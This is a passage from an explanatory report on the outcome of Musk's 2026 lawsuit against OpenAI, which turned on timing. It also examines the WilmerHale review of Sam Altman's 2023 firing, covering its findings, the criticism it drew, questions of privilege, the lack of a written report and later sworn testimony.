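The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit mission, or rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a competing business. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

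Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the jury had not found. Time limits serve a purpose in a case like this one, which depended on what a few people had meant in emails and conversations up to eleven years old. Musk's delay would not necessarily bar the attorneys general of California and Delaware from suing, but they had accepted OpenAI's restructuring without asking a court to decide whether the company had betrayed its mission.

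### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

It is unclear whether Musk filed an appeal. He would normally have had 30 days from the final judgment to file a notice of appeal. The May reports describe only his intention to appeal, including The Decoder's, which has "appeals" in its headline. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a Ninth Circuit ruling.

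An appeal would be difficult. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the date the deadline passed was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he identified a legal error, for example in the judge's instructions to jurors on deciding when the filing period began. Winning on that point would probably get him a new trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

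## The review's findings in March 2024 and how they were received

OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024, eight days after Musk first sued. It published the findings only as a six-paragraph summary from the Special Committee, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its lawyers concluded. OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including executives, members of the prior board and that board's advisers.

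### The findings

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the prior board. Its other main findings were:

- The prior board's public statement on 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed the firing would ease management problems and did not foresee how much it would disrupt OpenAI.
- They rushed, gave key stakeholders no warning, and neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman respond to their concerns.
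- They acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

In their 17 November statement, the directors accused Altman of not being consistently candid. WilmerHale confirmed that this was their real reason for removing him, but OpenAI did not say in its summary of the review whether he had misled the board.

The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" also sets a low bar, because very little conduct obliges a US board to dismiss a chief executive. A board can usually do so simply because it has lost confidence in him or her, so Altman's conduct could have justified his removal without requiring it.

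The Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse Altman's return, and Taylor said the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That presumably included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman.

Altman regained his board seat the same day. Three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and more board committees. It did not tie any of these changes to a particular finding. Although OpenAI strengthened its conflict policy, the summary does not mention Altman's outside investments, which the House Oversight Committee asked about two years later.

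### The sentence about investors

WilmerHale also found that the firing did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's technology development, its finances, or "its statements to investors, customers, or business partners".

This finding is about the directors' reasons for acting on 17 November. It does not answer the SEC's question of whether anyone had misled investors. If an executive had given investors false revenue figures in early 2023, for example, WilmerHale's finding would still be correct if the directors never found out, or if they knew but fired Altman for another reason.

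The finding is still weak evidence in OpenAI's favor. Directors who had seen signs of investor fraud would probably have counted it among their reasons. But Toner testified in 2026 that executives routinely left the board uninformed about major developments, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). If so, the directors could easily have missed a problem with investors.

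WilmerHale may itself have looked into OpenAI's statements to investors, since it evaluated "various corporate actions" and some issues that nobody had raised with the prior board. If it had concluded that OpenAI told investors the truth, the company would have had a strong reason to publish that conclusion nine days after the Wall Street Journal's story about the SEC. Perhaps WilmerHale never examined the question, or perhaps OpenAI's lawyers did not want to make a public claim that the SEC could test.

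Taylor seems to have gone further when he spoke to reporters on a short conference call, with Altman sitting beside him. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, wrote that Taylor said the review had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing. The Post also reported OpenAI's claim that WilmerHale "did not find any problems" with the company's statements to investors, and noted that the SEC was investigating that subject. Both claims are broader than the published finding. The Post was paraphrasing, so either Taylor overstated the result or the reporters simplified it.

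Other outlets also simplified the finding. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) omitted a qualification in the article's opening sentence, which said the investigation cleared Altman of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) took the review to mean that the board should not have fired Altman, but WilmerHale had found only that the board did not have to fire him. Gerut also thought the review put to rest speculation that he had done something nefarious, but noted that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

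### Critics and defenders in 2024

In 2023, before the public knew about the SEC inquiry, the lawyer Simon Gaugush told Bloomberg Law that the review "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. When the summary came out, Alex Heath of The Verge called it "frustratingly light on details", as quoted by Nieman Lab (2024).

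Mowshowitz went further and argued that the investigation "Probably Was Not Real". His main evidence was a Post report that WilmerHale had given one interviewee no way to share information confidentially. He thought investigators who wanted to find wrongdoing by Altman would have offered a confidential channel. His worry is reasonable because many of the witnesses still worked for Altman.

However, WilmerHale could not promise to keep secrets from its own client. Lawyers who investigate for a company normally warn employees that the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, which can choose to disclose what the employees say. WilmerHale could perhaps have set up an anonymous channel, like the hotline OpenAI created for future complaints.

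The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had predicted the outcome shortly before OpenAI announced it. Gwern had heard that WilmerHale was looking only at the firing, and argued that such a narrow review was unlikely to produce grounds for removing Altman. OpenAI described a somewhat wider scope, saying that WilmerHale also evaluated management and governance problems.

On the day of the announcement, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In an Economist essay that May, they wrote that senior leaders had described "a toxic culture of lying" under Altman. They complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had not released the investigation's report.

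Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind" of AI safety concern had made replacing Altman necessary. They quoted the list of subjects that had not prompted the firing, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

Their reply largely failed to address Toner and McCauley's accusation that Altman had been dishonest with his directors, which is not on WilmerHale's list. Altman's openness with a new board, just after he lost his job over candor, is also weak evidence of how he treated the old one.

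The SEC inquiry and Musk's lawsuit had little to do with this criticism. Mowshowitz quoted the Post's sentence about the SEC but based his argument on confidentiality and the lack of detail. Gwern called the dispute with Musk "irrelevant and unimportant". Toner and McCauley did not mention either in their March statement.

### Did outside scrutiny shape the review?

The SEC's subpoena probably did not cause the review, because OpenAI had agreed to a review before the SEC reportedly sent the subpoena. Musk's lawsuit came too late to have much effect on the investigation. Around the time of the suit, the New York Times reported that the inquiry was near its end and that the board could get the findings as soon as the following month, according to a headline in Gwern's reading list. By 29 February, WilmerHale had presumably done most of its interviews. The suit could still have affected how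 OpenAI worded the summary, which came out three days after the company's first public reply to Musk.

OpenAI knew about the SEC inquiry long before the public did, so the inquiry had more time to influence the review. For most of the review, the lawyers had to consider that the SEC might request anything WilmerHale wrote. That gave them a reason to limit what they wrote and, even more, what they published. This motive is inferred from the timing, and nobody involved appears to have confirmed it.

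The summary's mention of investors might reflect the SEC's influence, since investors were not part of WilmerHale's stated mandate. But the same sentence also covers safety, finances and the pace of development, all of which people had speculated about in November, so OpenAI may just have been responding to the rumors.

A better clue emerged in April 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the article in *OpenAI #16*, Altman got Summers and Taylor to drop a promised investigation of his earlier conduct and focus on narrow claims of possible crimes. Lawyers worried about the SEC or the Manhattan prosecutors would probably concentrate on those claims. But Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of Altman, and his summary does not fit well with OpenAI's statement that WilmerHale evaluated management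 and governance issues. Summers and Taylor could also have narrowed the review to protect the settlement that had brought Altman back.

### No written report

Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale delivered its findings in oral briefings and wrote no report. Many people in 2024 had assumed that WilmerHale had written a full report and that OpenAI was withholding it.

Accounts differ on who received those briefings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received them, but an anonymous person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". The directors could settle the matter, but outsiders cannot, because the accusation is anonymous and Altman described only what he believed.

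Lawyers often recommend oral reports for sensitive investigations for reasons of privilege. If the SEC or Musk had demanded a written report, OpenAI could probably have refused at first, because the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that a company's privilege can cover what employees tell its lawyers during an internal investigation.

OpenAI could have lost that protection in several ways:

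- **Giving the report to a regulator.** The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, ruled in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that voluntarily giving privileged documents to the government waives the privilege against private opponents too, even if the government agrees to keep them confidential. One of the people who lost that case was Marc Toberoff, who later represented Musk against OpenAI.
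- **Describing it to a regulator.** In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida held that a law firm had waived protection for its interview notes by summarizing them aloud to SEC staff.
- **Relying on it in court.** Judges generally do not let a company defend itself with its lawyers' conclusions while hiding the evidence behind them.

A company under SEC investigation can earn credit for cooperation by handing over the findings of an internal investigation, but doing so can also make those findings available to anyone who sues the company later. It is not known whether OpenAI shared any of WilmerHale's findings with the SEC.

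If there is no report, nobody can demand or leak it, but the findings remain mainly in the law firm's files and the memories of those who heard the briefings. Summers, one of the Special Committee's two members, left the board in November 2025, so a newer director who wants to know what WilmerHale concluded would have to ask Taylor or the firm.

A company can publish its findings despite these risks. In April 2017, the independent directors of Wells Fargo published a report of more than 100 pages on the bank's opening of accounts without customers' permission, while the bank was still facing government investigations and lawsuits. OpenAI could have made a similar choice, although it would have given its opponents more material to use against it.

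OpenAI avoided a written report of the review, but courts still ordered it to hand over its own records. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered the company to give Musk documents about Altman's firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Musk had requested them to investigate alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reports that another magistrate judge, in copyright litigation, later ordered OpenAI to hand over deposition transcripts from Musk's suit.

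Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers before the trial to exclude evidence about WilmerHale's findings, and she granted the request in part. He may have worried that jurors would treat the law firm's conclusion as a verdict on Altman.

Some directors told The New Yorker that doubts about the review's integrity could create "a need for another investigation". No second investigation appears to have followed. Altman sat on the board that would have had to order one. Courthouse News reported from Taylor's testimony that all but one of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the for-profit's board in May 2026. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee.

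### What witnesses said under oath in 2026

The sworn testimony that Musk's lawyers obtained supplies much of the detail that OpenAI left out of the summary.

Toner said in video testimony that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. CBS News reported that she described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. She said one starting point was when Sutskever confided his concerns. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said Altman's behavior had led to "repeated crisis events".

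Murati's testimony is especially useful because she was a senior executive, not one of the directors who fired Altman. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In March 2024, while still working for Altman, she had strongly denied a New York Times report that she was a major source of the information behind his firing. Her later testimony shows that she shared some of the directors' concerns, but it does not prove that she was a major source.

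SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman admitted "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", wording close to the summary's. But he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

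Both sides agree with WilmerHale that trust broke down, but they disagree about why. Under Altman's account, he may have told the directors too little without meaning to mislead them. That could explain a surprise such as the launch of ChatGPT, but it less easily explains Murati's complaint that he told different people opposite things.

The testimony also makes the summary's account of the board's inquiry look incomplete. WilmerHale was right that the directors had not conducted a full inquiry, because they never gave Altman a chance to answer. But Sutskever testified that he had spent months collecting evidence, and The New Yorker reported that he assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages. Farrow and Marantz found no single conclusive piece of evidence in the record, and in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* they described an accumulation of smaller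 incidents. Such incidents are easy to dismiss one at a time, and WilmerHale may have weighed them differently from the directors.

The finding about safety is harder to reconcile with the testimony. Sutskever told jurors he had worried that Altman's behavior was not conducive to developing AI safely, and he had made much the same point in his 2023 memos. McCauley linked her doubts about the board's oversight to the rising stakes for AI safety.

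WilmerHale may have meant that no particular unsafe product prompted the firing, which is compatible with all of this. But the directors seem to have cared about Altman's honesty partly because they depended on him for information about a technology they considered dangerous. Taylor and Summers' reference to "any kind" of safety concern therefore misled readers about why the directors had acted.

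The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati had left to start a competing company. Sutskever had also founded a competitor, but he estimated that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, so damaging the company could have cost him a great deal. He had backed Altman's return and said he regretted the firing. The jurors did not have to decide whom to believe about Altman's candor, because they found that Musk had sued too late.
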